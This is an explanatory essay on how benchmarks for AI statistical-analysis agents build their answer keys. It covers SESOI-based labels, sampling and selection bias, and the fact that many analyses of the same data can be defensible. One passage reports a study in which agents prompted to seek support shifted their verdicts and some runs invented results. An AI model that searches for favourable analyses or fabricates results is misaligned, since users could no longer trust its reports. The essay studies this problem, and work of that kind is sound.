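Stoffl and colleagues introduced the label because medical imaging studies are often small. One of their hypotheses is that, among lower-grade gliomas, tumours with a genetic change called 1p/19q codeletion have a smaller share of enhancing tissue, the part that lights up on a scan after an injection of contrast dye. Only 13 patients had the change, and 86 did not. The test's power to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations is 0.38, so it would miss such a difference more often than find it. If the only labels were "supported" and "refuted", an agent could score well on hypotheses like this by treating every non-significant result as a refutation.

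Having a separate "underpowered" label improves on a yes-or-no key, and it also makes the benchmark slightly harder. When Stoffl and colleagues merged "underpowered" into "refuted", the share of correct labels rose by 3.6 percentage points for the local team and 1.7 for the frontier team.

But the label is only as reliable as the SESOI used to assign it. The glioma hypothesis has a SESOI of 0.5, while every comparison of 30 heart patients with 30 others has one of 0.8. With a SESOI of 0.5, the HCM hypothesis would be "underpowered" too. Neither clinical question explains why the smallest meaningful effect should be larger in the heart.

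*VERITAS Experiments*, a guide to the benchmark's software, gives a different reason, describing the SESOI settings as "sized for the expected dataset scale". The settings for group comparisons are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With 30 patients per group, only 0.8 brings the power above 80%, so the SESOI here mostly reflects how many patients were available.

Lakens defends a similar approach. When neither theory nor practice establishes which effects matter, he suggests setting the bounds at the smallest effect that researchers have the resources to detect. That is reasonable as long as the conclusion is equally modest. Evidence against a difference of 0.8 standard deviations or more supports a much narrower claim than "refuted". Stoffl and colleagues accept that some fields may need to set their own thresholds.

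They also calculated how the labels would change if every hypothesis had the same setting:

| SESOI for group comparisons | Supported | Refuted | Underpowered | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32 | 14 | 13 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 19 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 32 | 23 | 4 | 5 |

The number of supported hypotheses stays at 32 because that label doesn't depend on the SESOI. The five invalid labels cannot change either, nor can those of the ten reversed hypotheses, where the effect is significant in the opposite direction. At most 17 of the 64 labels could therefore change, and nine do between the strictest and the loosest setting. Stoffl and colleagues conclude that the choice of SESOI has limited influence. Nine is a small share of all 64 labels, but it is more than half of those that could change.

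### What the agents scored

On the 59 testable hypotheses, the frontier team's majority verdict was correct 81.4% of the time and the local team's 71.2%. The best results for a single model without a team were 76.3% for GPT-5.2 and 66.1% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model also used in the local team. These figures exclude runs without a verdict. When Stoffl and colleagues counted unfinished runs as wrong, accuracy over individual runs fell from 81.0% to 75.6% for the frontier team and from 71.4% to 58.8% for the local one.

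They also scored the labels that the rule assigns to the agents' own statistics. The frontier team's statistics led to the right label in 90.0% of runs on heart hypotheses but only 50.7% of runs on brain tumour hypotheses, which include survival analyses and models with several variables.

Some of the errors in the verdicts come from the benchmark's design. In every group comparison, the agents must calculate power for an effect of 0.5, whatever SESOI the key uses. If the power is below 80% and the result is not significant, they must answer "inconclusive". With 30 patients per group the power is 0.48, so an agent that finds no significant difference must answer "inconclusive" to the HCM hypothesis, which was the majority answer of both teams. The key uses an SESOI of 0.8, and its answer is "no". The grading program therefore accepted the label derived from the agents' statistics but rejected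 the agents' own verdict from the same statistics.

### Positive controls that the key refutes

Stoffl and colleagues do not say how many of the 37 positive controls failed, but a count through their list finds five:

| Positive control | Patients | Stated power | Frontier team's majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| cardiac_19: the full left ventricle holds less blood in HCM patients than in controls | 30 and 30 | 0.86 | inconclusive |
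| glioma_12: grade IV patients with more than 10 mL of enhancing tumour die sooner | 395 | above 0.99 | no |
| glioma_20: dead tissue makes up a larger share of the tumour in grade IV than in grade II | 396 and 56 | 0.94 | no |
| glioma_21: swelling (oedema) makes up a larger share in grade IV than in grade II | 396 and 56 | 0.94 | no |
| glioma_24: grade IV patients with a larger share of dead tissue die sooner | 395 | above 0.99 | no |

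Most of these five have a simpler explanation than that the patients in the dataset happen to differ from patients in general.

The hypotheses about dead tissue and swelling belong to a set of three positive controls. The third, that enhancing tissue makes up a larger share of the tumour in grade IV, is "supported". If these three kinds of tissue make up the whole tumour, their shares add up to 100%, so their average shares cannot all be larger in grade IV, in this dataset or any other. The key compares ranks instead of averages, so all three hypotheses could hold in unusual cases, but expecting them to was still a poor assumption.

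Doctors are probably thinking of the amount of each tissue, and the key does support the hypotheses that grade IV tumours contain more dead tissue and more swelling by volume. In an invented example, swelling makes up 30 mL of a 40 mL grade II tumour, or 75%. A 100 mL grade IV tumour with 60 mL of swelling has twice as much swelling, but it makes up only 60% of the tumour.

The benchmark also contains a hypothesis closely related to the one about 10 mL of enhancing tumour. When the analysis uses the exact volume, the key supports the claim that grade IV patients with more enhancing tumour die sooner, but it refutes the claim when the analysis only divides the same patients at 10 mL. This division loses information because it treats a tumour of 11 mL like one of 60 mL. An agent that answers "no" to the 10 mL hypothesis matches the key, but a reader who concludes that the amount of enhancing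 tumour has no bearing on survival would contradict another label in the same key.

This refutation may also rest on a mistake in the power calculation. For survival, the paper uses the formula λ = ln(HR₀) × √(D × p₁ × p₂). HR₀ is the smallest hazard ratio of interest, here 1.5, which means that one group's death rate is 1.5 times the other's. D is the number of deaths, and p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of patients in the two groups. With 228 deaths and two equal groups, λ is 3.06 and the power is 0.86. Unequal groups give lower power, so the stated figure of more than 0.99 cannot come from this formula. If the smaller group had fewer than about 30% of the patients, the power would be below 80% and the correct label would be "underpowered". This was the most common label for the frontier team's own statistics on this hypothesis, though some of its runs may have analysed different patients.

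Stoffl and colleagues describe the link between the share of dead tissue and survival as "expected but borderline", so a non-significant result there is not very surprising. The HCM hypothesis is therefore the best candidate for a real difference between this dataset and the population. Even so, a non-significant result from 60 people with a SESOI of 0.8 is compatible with a true but moderate reduction in volume. Stoffl and colleagues do not report p-values or effect sizes for any of the five, so readers cannot see how close each one came to "supported".

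The hypothesis about the share of dead tissue even has two different labels, "refuted" in its description and "supported" in the table of results. The description is probably right, since 37 positive controls minus five refuted ones leaves 32, the number of supported hypotheses in the sensitivity analysis. The table of results has 34. The two extra ones are the dead tissue hypothesis and the hypothesis that grade IV patients with a mutation in the IDH gene live longer, which the main text gives as an example of "underpowered". These two conflicts happen not to affect either team's total of correct majority verdicts. Both teams answered "yes" about IDH and "no" about dead tissue, so each gets one point from the two hypotheses whichever pair of labels is right.

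## How far can a dataset's answer be from the truth about the population?

A dataset can give a different answer from the population for four reasons. Sampling error is the chance difference between the people in the dataset and others who could equally well have been in it. Selection means some people were more likely to get into the dataset than others, for reasons connected with the question. Measurement error is the difference between a recorded value and the quantity the hypothesis is about. The relation may also differ between places or periods. A bigger dataset reliably reduces only sampling error.

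### If 100 hospitals ran the same study

Suppose 100 hospitals each scan 30 patients and 30 controls, all chosen at random, and some measurement is truly 0.2 standard deviations lower in patients. About 12 hospitals would get a significant result, and the other 88 would not, although the hypothesis is true. Under the VERITAS rule, with its SESOI of 0.8 for groups of this size, each of those 88 results counts as "refuted".

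| True difference (standard deviations) | Studies labelled "supported" | Studies labelled "refuted" | Average difference observed in the "supported" studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12% | 88% | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 52% | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 86% | 14% | 0.87 |

If "refuted" means that patients do not have a lower value, every refutation in this table is false of the population. Stoffl and colleagues encourage that reading by explaining a non-significant result with enough power as "no effect". "Refuted" could also mean "not lower by 0.8 or more", a more careful reading that would be wrong only in the bottom row, but the hypotheses do not mention 0.8.

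Sampling error hardly matters for the claim that DCM patients have a lower LVEF, because the difference is about six standard deviations and practically every hospital would find it. Sampling error does matter when the difference is modest, as it may well be for the HCM hypothesis.

### Why significant results exaggerate

With 30 people in each group, only observed differences above about 0.52 standard deviations are significant. If the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations, every significant result in the right direction is therefore at least 2.6 times the true difference, and the average is about 3.2 times.

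A statistically significant result can exaggerate the size of an effect or get its direction wrong. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls these type M (magnitude) and type S (sign) errors. One of its examples is a survey that linked women's menstrual cycles to their voting intentions, reporting a difference of 17 percentage points with a standard error of about 8. Gelman and Carlin considered a true difference of 2 points more plausible, which would give the survey a power of 6%. Significant results from such a survey would exaggerate the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) uses these figures as a warning to readers of clinical trials.

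The same problem is milder in clinical trials. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that the median power of the randomised trials it examined was 0.13. At that power, a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9.

An answer key that stores a significant estimate can contain the same exaggeration. The odds ratio and p-value stored for the PTEN task in P-Bench imply a standard error of about 0.21 on the logarithmic scale, so an odds ratio below 1 is significant there only if it is below about 0.67. If the odds of metastatic disease were truly 15% lower in patients with a mutation, any significant estimate in that direction would be a reduction of at least 33%. Benchmark builders may make this worse by how they choose datasets. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) notes that benchmark datasets typically have a clear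 answer because they are chosen for having one, and small samples that happen to exaggerate an effect are more likely to seem to have one.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these two measures do not help researchers design or interpret studies. It recommends testing whether an effect exceeds a stated minimum. This test would be a better rule for assigning the VERITAS label "supported", but it would not remove the exaggeration, because keeping only large estimates favors those inflated by chance.

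In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) used three datasets, with about 50,000 people in total, to measure how strongly features of brain scans correlate with traits such as cognitive ability. In 3,928 children, the median correlation was 0.01, and the largest that replicated in other children was 0.16. The team then drew random groups of 25, about the size of a typical imaging study. At that size, the 99% confidence interval was ±0.52, so a true correlation of 0.1 could come out anywhere between −0.42 and 0.62, and two groups could give opposite answers. Even with 1,000 people, half of the significant correlations were inflated by a factor of at least two.

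*Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies* (Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet, 2025) criticises the resampling method used to estimate such error rates. But the interval for 25 people does not depend on that method, since the textbook formula gives almost the same width, 0.50 on either side. *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (Spisak, Bingel and Wager, 2023) argues that models combining many brain features can give replicable results with fewer people. For a hypothesis about one brain feature and one trait, however, an answer key computed from a few dozen scans would mostly reflect chance.

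### Who gets into the dataset

All of these calculations assume random sampling, which is rare in medicine. Xiao-Li Meng's *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018) gives an exact formula for how far a dataset's average is from the population's:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the dataset, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population. ρ is the correlation between the outcome and inclusion, a variable that is 1 for people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else. The covariance between inclusion and the outcome equals f times the error. By the definition of a correlation, dividing this covariance by the standard deviation of inclusion, √(f(1 − f)), and that of the outcome, σ, gives ρ. Solving for the error then gives the formula.

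Suppose a dataset covers 1% of the population, and the correlation between inclusion and outcome is only 0.01. The error is 0.01 × √99, or about 0.1 standard deviations. This error is the same whether the dataset has 100 people out of 10,000 or a million out of 100 million. A random sample of a million would typically be off by 0.001 standard deviations, so the dataset of a million is no more accurate than a random sample of about 100.

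Meng applies this to the 2016 US presidential election. From survey data, he estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting a voting intention and intending to vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, an estimate based on answers from 2.3 million people (1% of eligible voters) is about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

Medical datasets usually cover much less than 1% of the people with a disease. For 30 patients out of 300,000, the square root in the formula is 100, and a correlation of 0.005 shifts the average by half a standard deviation. Nobody can calculate this correlation from the dataset alone, because it depends on the outcomes of people who are not in it.

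UK Biobank, one of the three datasets that Marek's team used, is a large study of British volunteers who joined between the ages of 40 and 69. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants With Those of the General Population* (Fry et al., 2017) reports that only 5.5% of the 9.2 million people invited took part. At ages 70 to 74, the death rate was 46% lower for men in the study than for men in the general population, and 56% lower for women. If 2% of men that age die in a year, a very weak correlation between taking part and dying, −0.016, would be enough to produce the difference among men.

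VERITAS mostly compares groups, which reduces the error from an unrepresentative sample. If a hospital's patients and its controls are both healthier than average to the same degree, the two errors cancel in the comparison. Fry and colleagues similarly expect many links between exposures and diseases in UK Biobank to hold in the wider population, even though its disease rates do not.

The link between two things in a dataset can differ from the link in the population when both affect who is included. Statisticians call this collider bias. In an invented town of 10,000 people, two unrelated heart conditions, A and B, each affect 10% of residents, so 100 people have both. The local hospital scans half of those with only one condition, three quarters of those with both, and 5% of everyone else. Among the people scanned, 14% of those with A also have B, compared with 53% of those without A. A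 sound analysis of these scans would conclude that people with A are much less likely to have B, even though the conditions are unrelated in the town. More scans from the same hospital would make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

Dataset builders also choose deliberately whom to include. Four in five people in ACDC have heart disease. One VERITAS hypothesis is that height correlates with the volume of the full left ventricle across all 150 people, and another is about weight and LVEF in a group that is half DCM patients and half controls. No natural population has these proportions, and a correlation across a mixture of groups can change when the proportions change.

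### Groups sorted by the measurement being tested

Some VERITAS hypotheses are true because of how the builders of ACDC sorted the patients. The *Databases* page of CREATIS, the laboratory that distributes ACDC, lists the criteria. A DCM patient must have an LVEF below 40% and a left ventricle that holds more than 100 mL per square metre of body surface when full. An HCM patient must have more than 110 grams of left ventricular muscle per square metre, several thickened segments and a normal LVEF. CREATIS's *Classification rules* defines "normal" here as above 55%.

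These criteria decide several answers in advance, provided that the controls have ordinary hearts:

| Hypothesis | Criterion that decides it |
|---|---|
| LVEF is lower in DCM patients than in controls | DCM requires an LVEF below 40% |
| A larger share of the blood stays in the left ventricle after it contracts in DCM | the same, because this share is 100% minus LVEF |
| The full left ventricle is larger for body size in DCM | DCM requires more than 100 mL per square metre |
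| LVEF is higher in HCM than in DCM | HCM requires more than 55% and DCM less than 40% |
| LVEF is lower after a heart attack than in controls | this group requires an LVEF below 40% |
| The left ventricle has more muscle in HCM than in controls | HCM requires more than 110 g per square metre |

The selection criteria determine or nearly determine the answers to 12 of the 29 testable heart hypotheses on the list, including reversed versions. Another four are about the size or pumping of the right ventricle in patients selected because that ventricle was abnormal. The criteria make those answers likely but not certain, because patients could qualify on either measurement alone.

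The result of comparing HCM with DCM was predictable without looking at any scans. Every HCM patient has a higher LVEF than every DCM patient, so the averages must differ by at least 15 percentage points. A Mann-Whitney test on two non-overlapping groups of 30 always gives a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

"Supported" is probably still the right label for the population, because doctors elsewhere also use a low LVEF to diagnose DCM. But the difference of 42.6 points between DCM patients and controls is a poor estimate of the difference in the population, although its confidence interval is only seven points wide. Cardiologists also diagnose DCM in some people with an LVEF between 40% and 50%, and some people with HCM develop weak pumping as the disease advances. ACDC's criteria keep both out of the relevant groups, and CREATIS also advises against putting patients with borderline values into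 a group. These exclusions widen the gap between groups and narrow the spread within them.

The clear separation makes ACDC useful for its original purpose, training and testing image-analysis software. Bernard, Lalande and colleagues report in *Deep Learning Techniques for Automatic MRI Cardiac Multi-structures Segmentation and Diagnosis* that the best program diagnosed patients with an accuracy of 0.96. For the same reason, the 12 hypotheses are good checks of whether an agent can measure a heart and run a statistical test, though getting them right is weak evidence that it can find out something about heart disease.

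The criteria for HCM do not mention the volume of the full ventricle, so they did not determine the answer to the positive control that failed. They may still have affected it, because a larger chamber needs more muscle to surround it, even if the wall is no thicker. Requiring a high muscle mass could therefore favour HCM patients with large chambers and hide a reduction in volume that exists among HCM patients in general.

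### What the scanner and the experts record

Random measurement error makes true correlations look weaker. Researchers usually measure this error by reliability, which is 1 when repeated measurements of the same people agree perfectly. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Marek and colleagues give a reliability of 0.90 for a test of cognitive ability. For the strength of connections between brain regions, they give 0.48 in the dataset of children and 0.79 in a dataset of young adults who spent three times as long in the scanner. A true correlation of 0.20 would then appear as 0.13 in the children and 0.17 in the young adults. Adding more children would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.13.

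When groups are compared, random error increases the spread within each group and so reduces the standardised difference between them. Suppose the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations, and the error has half the standard deviation of the real differences between people. The standardised difference then shrinks to 0.45, and the power of a study with 30 people per group falls from 48% to 40%. ACDC's scans plausibly introduce such error, because they show the heart in slices every 5 or 10 mm and the volume between slices has to be estimated.

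An error that affects only one group is worse, because it can create a difference or hide one. The papillary muscles, small muscles inside the left ventricle, are often enlarged in HCM. If experts include them when outlining the chamber, they overestimate the volume of blood, and by more in HCM patients than in controls. This would also work against the hypothesis that failed. An agent whose software follows the same convention would repeat the error and match the answer key.

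### Other hospitals and other years

Even perfect measurements of a random sample describe only the place and time they came from. The University Hospital of Dijon made all the ACDC scans over six years on two scanners. Stoffl and colleagues also took all their brain tumour data from one university.

One of the brain tumour hypotheses depends heavily on treatment. The hypothesis is that patients with glioblastoma, the most aggressive type of glioma, live longer if their tumour has a chemical change called MGMT methylation, after adjustment for age and the extent of surgery. In the frontier team's run, the death rate was 29% lower with methylation (hazard ratio 0.712, 95% interval 0.532 to 0.954), and the answer key also marks the hypothesis as "supported".

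Methylation switches off MGMT, a repair gene that protects tumour cells from the drug temozolomide. *MGMT Gene Silencing and Benefit from Temozolomide in Glioblastoma* (Hegi et al., 2005) compared patients from a randomised trial. Among those who received radiotherapy and temozolomide, median survival was 21.7 months with methylation and 12.7 months without it, a difference of 9 months. Among those who began with radiotherapy alone, it was 15.3 and 11.8 months, a difference of 3.5 months. "Patients with MGMT methylation live longer" may be true with or without the drug, but a small study in a hospital without temozolomide could easily miss it.

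The definition of "glioblastoma" also changed in 2021, when the World Health Organization restricted it to tumours without a mutation in the IDH gene. VERITAS uses the word for all grade IV tumours, and 28 of the 395 patients (7%) in its survival analyses have the mutation. Under the current definition, those patients have a different disease, usually with a better outlook.

Relations do not always vary this much. Marek and colleagues compared children from 21 sites in the United States with young American adults and middle-aged or older British volunteers. With 900 people from each dataset, the strongest 1% of correlations between brain connections and cognitive ability began at 0.11 for the children, 0.12 for the young adults and 0.09 for the British volunteers. The typical strength of such relations therefore seems to generalize well, although this does not show that the same connections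 matter in each group. A benchmark builder cannot tell from one hospital's data whether a relation will hold elsewhere.

### Is the dataset the right target?

Defenders of dataset-level keys say that it is only fair to ask an agent what its data show, and the table of repeated studies quantifies their point. If the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations and the key stores the population-level truth, a flawless analysis of 30 patients and 30 controls will match the key only 48% of the time. An agent that ignores the data and repeats the textbook will always match it, so such a key would reward recall over honest analysis.

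Computing the answer key from the data also keeps out mistakes in published conclusions. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) could check 22 of a biology benchmark's questions against the supplied data. The data did not support the benchmark's answers to four of them.

Critics reply that the hypotheses are worded as claims about patients, and that people ask about DCM to learn about more than 60 people in Dijon. Stoffl and colleagues themselves describe VERITAS's task as "population-level hypothesis testing", in contrast to that of a system that diagnoses individuals. The use of significance tests also supports the critics, because analysts calculate p-values to learn about people they haven't measured. If only the 60 scans mattered, comparing the two averages would answer the question without a p-value.

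The dataset's answer is the right target for grading an analysis, but a user of the agent wants an answer about the population. Problems arise when one label is used both to grade the analysis and to represent the truth about the population.

An obvious remedy is to ask about the dataset itself. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. It includes 36 claims from three studies of Alzheimer's disease, and the two claims presented in detail both begin with "In these data". Agents receive records of 5,029 people from a long-running American study and must call each claim supported, contradicted or undetermined. To prepare the answer key, experts reviewed a reference analysis of each claim, considering the uncertainty of its result and the population it describes.

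One claim is that people without symptoms develop dementia faster if they have both amyloid and tau, two proteins linked to Alzheimer's, than if they have neither. In the reference analysis, 6 of 36 people with both proteins developed dementia, compared with 2 of 342 people with neither. The other claim is that people whose tau builds up faster also decline faster. The builders tested both claims by redrawing the participants at random many times and repeating the analysis each time. The dementia claim held in 98% of the repeats and is labeled "supported" in the key, while the tau claim held in 68% and is labeled "undetermined".

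Taken literally, the words "In these data" make redrawing participants unnecessary, because the counts already show that 6 of 36 is a larger share than 2 of 342. Redrawing shows how much the result might vary between samples, which is a question about the population. It covers only sampling error, since every redrawn group comes from the same volunteers.

Claude Opus 5.5 called both claims "supported" in all three of its runs, and GPT-6-astra called both "undetermined" in all three of its own, so each was right about one claim and wrong about the other. Over all 36 claims, each model matched the key in 79 of 108 judgments. Neither ever called a claim "contradicted" when the key said "supported", or the reverse, so all their disagreements with the key were about whether the evidence was strong enough for a definite answer. Zhong and colleagues treat these as errors in weighing evidence, and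 some clearly are. GPT-6-astra withheld judgment on the dementia claim although its own confidence interval excluded the possibility of no difference. But Claude's "supported" for the tau claim is defensible if the question is about these data, where it found a positive relation in every run. The three extra words did not make clear whether the agents had to answer that question or one about the population.

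The question could be worded more strictly: "In these 60 scans, does a two-sided Mann-Whitney test at the 0.05 level find a smaller full left ventricle in HCM patients?" This version has one correct answer and is clearly about these scans rather than HCM in general. But it tells the agent which test to use, so the benchmark no longer measures whether the agent can choose one. It also leaves out the interpretation of the result, which is where the two models in NIBench differed.

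It would be more useful to ask the agent for two answers. The agent would first report the difference in the scans with its confidence interval, which a program can compare with the reference computation. It would then choose a conclusion about HCM patients in general from a fixed list that includes "cannot be determined from these data". Builders would have to decide in advance which conclusions the interval and the recruitment method support, and experts could disagree about that. For the HCM hypothesis, an agent could then report that 60 scans from one hospital show no significant difference and that this does not overturn the accepted clinical view, without losing a point for either answer.

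## What if several analyses of the same data are defensible?

Several analyses of the same scans can be defensible, but an answer key normally stores the result of only one. To test whether the full left ventricle holds less blood in HCM patients than in controls, an analyst first has to decide whether to keep all 60 people or exclude those whose heart outlines look unreliable. The analyst can express volume in millilitres or relative to body size, since larger people have larger hearts. They can also adjust for covariates such as height or leave them out, and can compare averages or ranks. Two options at each of these four steps make 16 analyses, and a cardiologist could defend most of them. Stoffl and colleagues use both definitions of volume for DCM patients, in two separate hypotheses.

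### Human teams with the same data

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) tested how much such decisions matter by giving 29 teams of researchers the same records of football players and referees. Each team analyzed whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. According to *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026), the teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Because red cards are rare, these estimates range from about 11% fewer red cards for players with dark skin to almost three times as many. A benchmark builder who picked one of these teams at random to write the answer key would have had a 31% chance of storing "no significant bias".

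In a later study, Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Gao and Xiao (2026) point out in *When AI Analysts Disagree* that these teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Breznau's group also recorded the teams' decisions and tried to use them to explain why the results varied, but Balaji and colleagues report that 95.2% of the variance remained unexplained. Some of that may be because the decisions were recorded too coarsely, but it suggests that a list of the obvious choices would not have predicted a team's answer. The teams' opinions were only weakly related to their results in both studies, so they would not have predicted the answer either.

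### AI analysts disagree too

Bertran and colleagues repeated the football study with AI agents and added two other datasets. They used a randomised trial by METR to test whether AI help makes programmers slower, and a series of American election surveys to test whether people who watch more television news have policy positions closer to their stated ideology. They fixed the estimand for each question, so agents could not disagree merely because one reported an odds ratio and another a difference in risk.

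The agents ran on four models, and each received one of five instructions. One instruction was neutral, one described the hypothesis as plausible, and one described it as implausible. The fourth asked the agent to look for supporting analyses within accepted practice, and the fifth openly encouraged it to keep searching until it found support. A separate AI auditor then read the record of each run and rejected runs with faults such as invented results or the wrong estimand. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

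On the election surveys, even the runs that the auditor approved included both positive and negative effects. The agents' instructions also changed their conclusions. The share of "supported" verdicts was higher among agents encouraged to search for support than among agents told that the hypothesis was implausible, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the programming trial. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible had a modest effect. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most aggressive instruction and 23% of those with the neutral one, which narrowed the gap in verdicts but did not close it. It is uncertain how many of the approved analyses a human statistician would accept, and Bertran and colleagues call the evaluation of such auditors an open question.

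Benchmarks usually give every agent the same neutral instruction, so disagreement among agents with the same task is the more relevant problem for an answer key. Gao and Xiao measured this disagreement with 150 agents built on Claude Code, 100 using the model Sonnet 4.6 and 50 using Opus 4.6. Each agent received ten years of trades and price quotes for SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500 share index, and tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed. The design follows a study by Menkveld and colleagues (2024), in which 164 teams of finance researchers did about 27 person-years of work, while the AI version took 25 hours and cost $1,558.

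| Market property | Median estimate (% change per year) | Range of the middle half of estimates (points) | Choice that explains most variance | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | signed or absolute values | 17% |
| Quoted spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Realised spread | 4.75 | 5.28 | how to weight trades | 14% |
| Volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | dollars or shares | 95% |
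| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Price impact | −10.31 | 10.34 | which measure of impact | 62% |

One choice accounts for most of the variance in volume, quoted spread and price impact. For volatility, agents that made the same choice also got nearly the same answer, within 0.12 points of each other. Gao and Xiao's conclusion that a few choices produce most of the disagreement holds less strongly for the other two properties. For efficiency, agents that made the same choice could still differ as much as the whole group did.

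Agents disagreed about volume because the word did not specify whether to count dollars or shares. Those that counted dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both are right. The fund's share price rose, so people traded fewer shares for more money. An answer key with only one of these answers would mark the other as wrong.

### Should the agents have adjusted for tumour grade?

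A similar dispute arose over glioma_02, the VERITAS hypothesis that "IDH-wildtype tumors have significantly larger enhancing tumor volumes than IDH-mutant tumors." Wildtype tumours have no mutation in the IDH gene. The reference computation compares ranks across 495 patients and finds one of the strongest effects in the benchmark, with a p-value of 9.67 × 10⁻²⁹ and a rank-biserial correlation of 0.71. This correlation means that if someone drew one patient from each group at random, the wildtype tumour would have more enhancing tissue about 85% of the time.

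Stoffl and colleagues examined five runs by their frontier team, and none matched the key. One stopped because of a formatting error. In the other four, the agents fitted a regression that included tumour grade as well as IDH status. The coefficient for IDH status was −0.137, with a p-value of 0.593, and the agents answered "no".

Adjusting for grade means comparing tumours of the same grade. Whether that is sensible depends on whether grade is a confounder or a mediator. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so it can create a link between them even if neither affects the other. Analysts adjust for confounders to remove such links. A mediator is a step on the way from cause to outcome, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect the analyst may want to measure. Stoffl and colleagues argue that grade is a mediator here, because wildtype tumours are mostly grade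 IV and grade IV tumours have the most enhancing tissue.

In an invented example, every grade IV tumour has 30 mL of enhancing tissue and every grade II tumour has 2 mL, whatever its IDH status. If 90% of wildtype tumours and 30% of mutant ones are grade IV, and the rest are grade II, wildtype tumours average 27.2 mL and mutant ones 10.4 mL. Among tumours of the same grade, the difference is zero. These numbers would be the same whether grade was a mediator or a confounder, so no calculation on the dataset can show which of the two it is. The argument that it is a mediator comes from biology. IDH mutations arise early in a tumour's development, so a high grade is unlikely to determine whether a tumour has one.

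The hypothesis could refer to three estimands. The first is the unadjusted difference between the two groups of patients. The second is the total effect of IDH status on enhancing tissue, including any effect through grade. The third, which the agents estimated, is the difference between tumours of the same grade.

The wording suggests the plain difference, since it compares two groups without mentioning causes or grade. On that reading, no adjustment is needed, and "supported" is the right label for these data whether grade is a confounder or a mediator. The builders also name the adjustment when they want one, as in glioma_27, which states that wildtype tumours have a larger share of enhancing tissue after adjustment for grade. That hypothesis is also labelled "supported" in the key. So the agents' answer to glioma_02 was wrong, but the simpler explanation is that they answered a different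 question.

Their question was reasonable, since a doctor who already knows the grade may want to know whether IDH status adds any information. The benchmark's validity checks also require adjustment or separate analyses when a correlation mixes patient groups, so the builders often expect adjustment. In another experiment, Stoffl and colleagues let an agent that criticises the other agents' work take part in every phase, including planning. The share of correct labels fell by 10.2 percentage points, partly because this agent recommended adjusted tests over simple comparisons, which led to mismatches with the answer key.

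Even for tumours of the same grade, "inconclusive" would have been a better answer to the agents' question than "no", although the grading program would have marked it wrong too. The 95% confidence interval, converted from logarithms, runs from roughly 47% less enhancing tissue to 44% more. Few patients contribute to this comparison, because only 28 of 395 grade IV tumours have the mutation and only 10 of 56 grade II tumours lack it.

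### When a few tumours decide the result

In P-Bench's task on the link between a tumour's mutation burden (how many mutations it has) and purity (the share of cancer cells in the sample), the result depends on the choice of test. GPT-5.4 noticed the few extreme points but still fitted a straight line, and found a significant link. Fisher-R1 used Spearman's rank correlation and found no significant link, which matched the answer key.

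In an invented example, 50 tumours show no correlation between burden and purity. Adding one tumour whose burden is ten standard deviations above the average and whose purity is three above raises the ordinary correlation to 0.32 (p = 0.02). The rank correlation is only 0.06 (p = 0.69), because the new tumour takes the top rank on both measures however extreme its values are.

Miao and colleagues call the regression result a false discovery. They have good reason to doubt its p-value, which is unreliable when a handful of points determine the slope. But "false discovery" implies no link in the population, and a non-significant rank test cannot establish that. The two methods also estimate different things. Regression estimates the average change in purity for each additional mutation, while Spearman's method measures how strongly tumours with more mutations tend to rank higher in purity.

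How an analyst should treat the extreme points depends on where they came from. If they are recording errors, or outliers that the builders inserted, the analyst should limit their influence. If they are real tumours with very many mutations, they belong to the population, and the population's true slope may well differ from zero. A careful agent could run the regression with and without them and report that the result depends on a few tumours. But P-Bench requires one p-value and one decision, so the agent would still have to choose which result to submit.

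Miao and colleagues accept that several procedures may be defensible for one task, so they did not reward Fisher-R1 for using a particular method during training. But they rewarded it mostly for getting close to one reference p-value, so a defensible method that gave a different p-value still earned less. Their analysis of failures suggests that much depends on analytic choices. In one set of runs, the 7-billion-parameter version of Fisher-R1 did not match the reference answer on 213 of 425 tasks. The team attributed 78 of these failures to the choice of model or design and 65 to the handling of flawed data, and found none in which the agent had made the same choices as the reference analysis and merely miscalculated the p-value. They count all 213 as errors, although some of the agent's choices may have been defensible.

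### What benchmark builders can do

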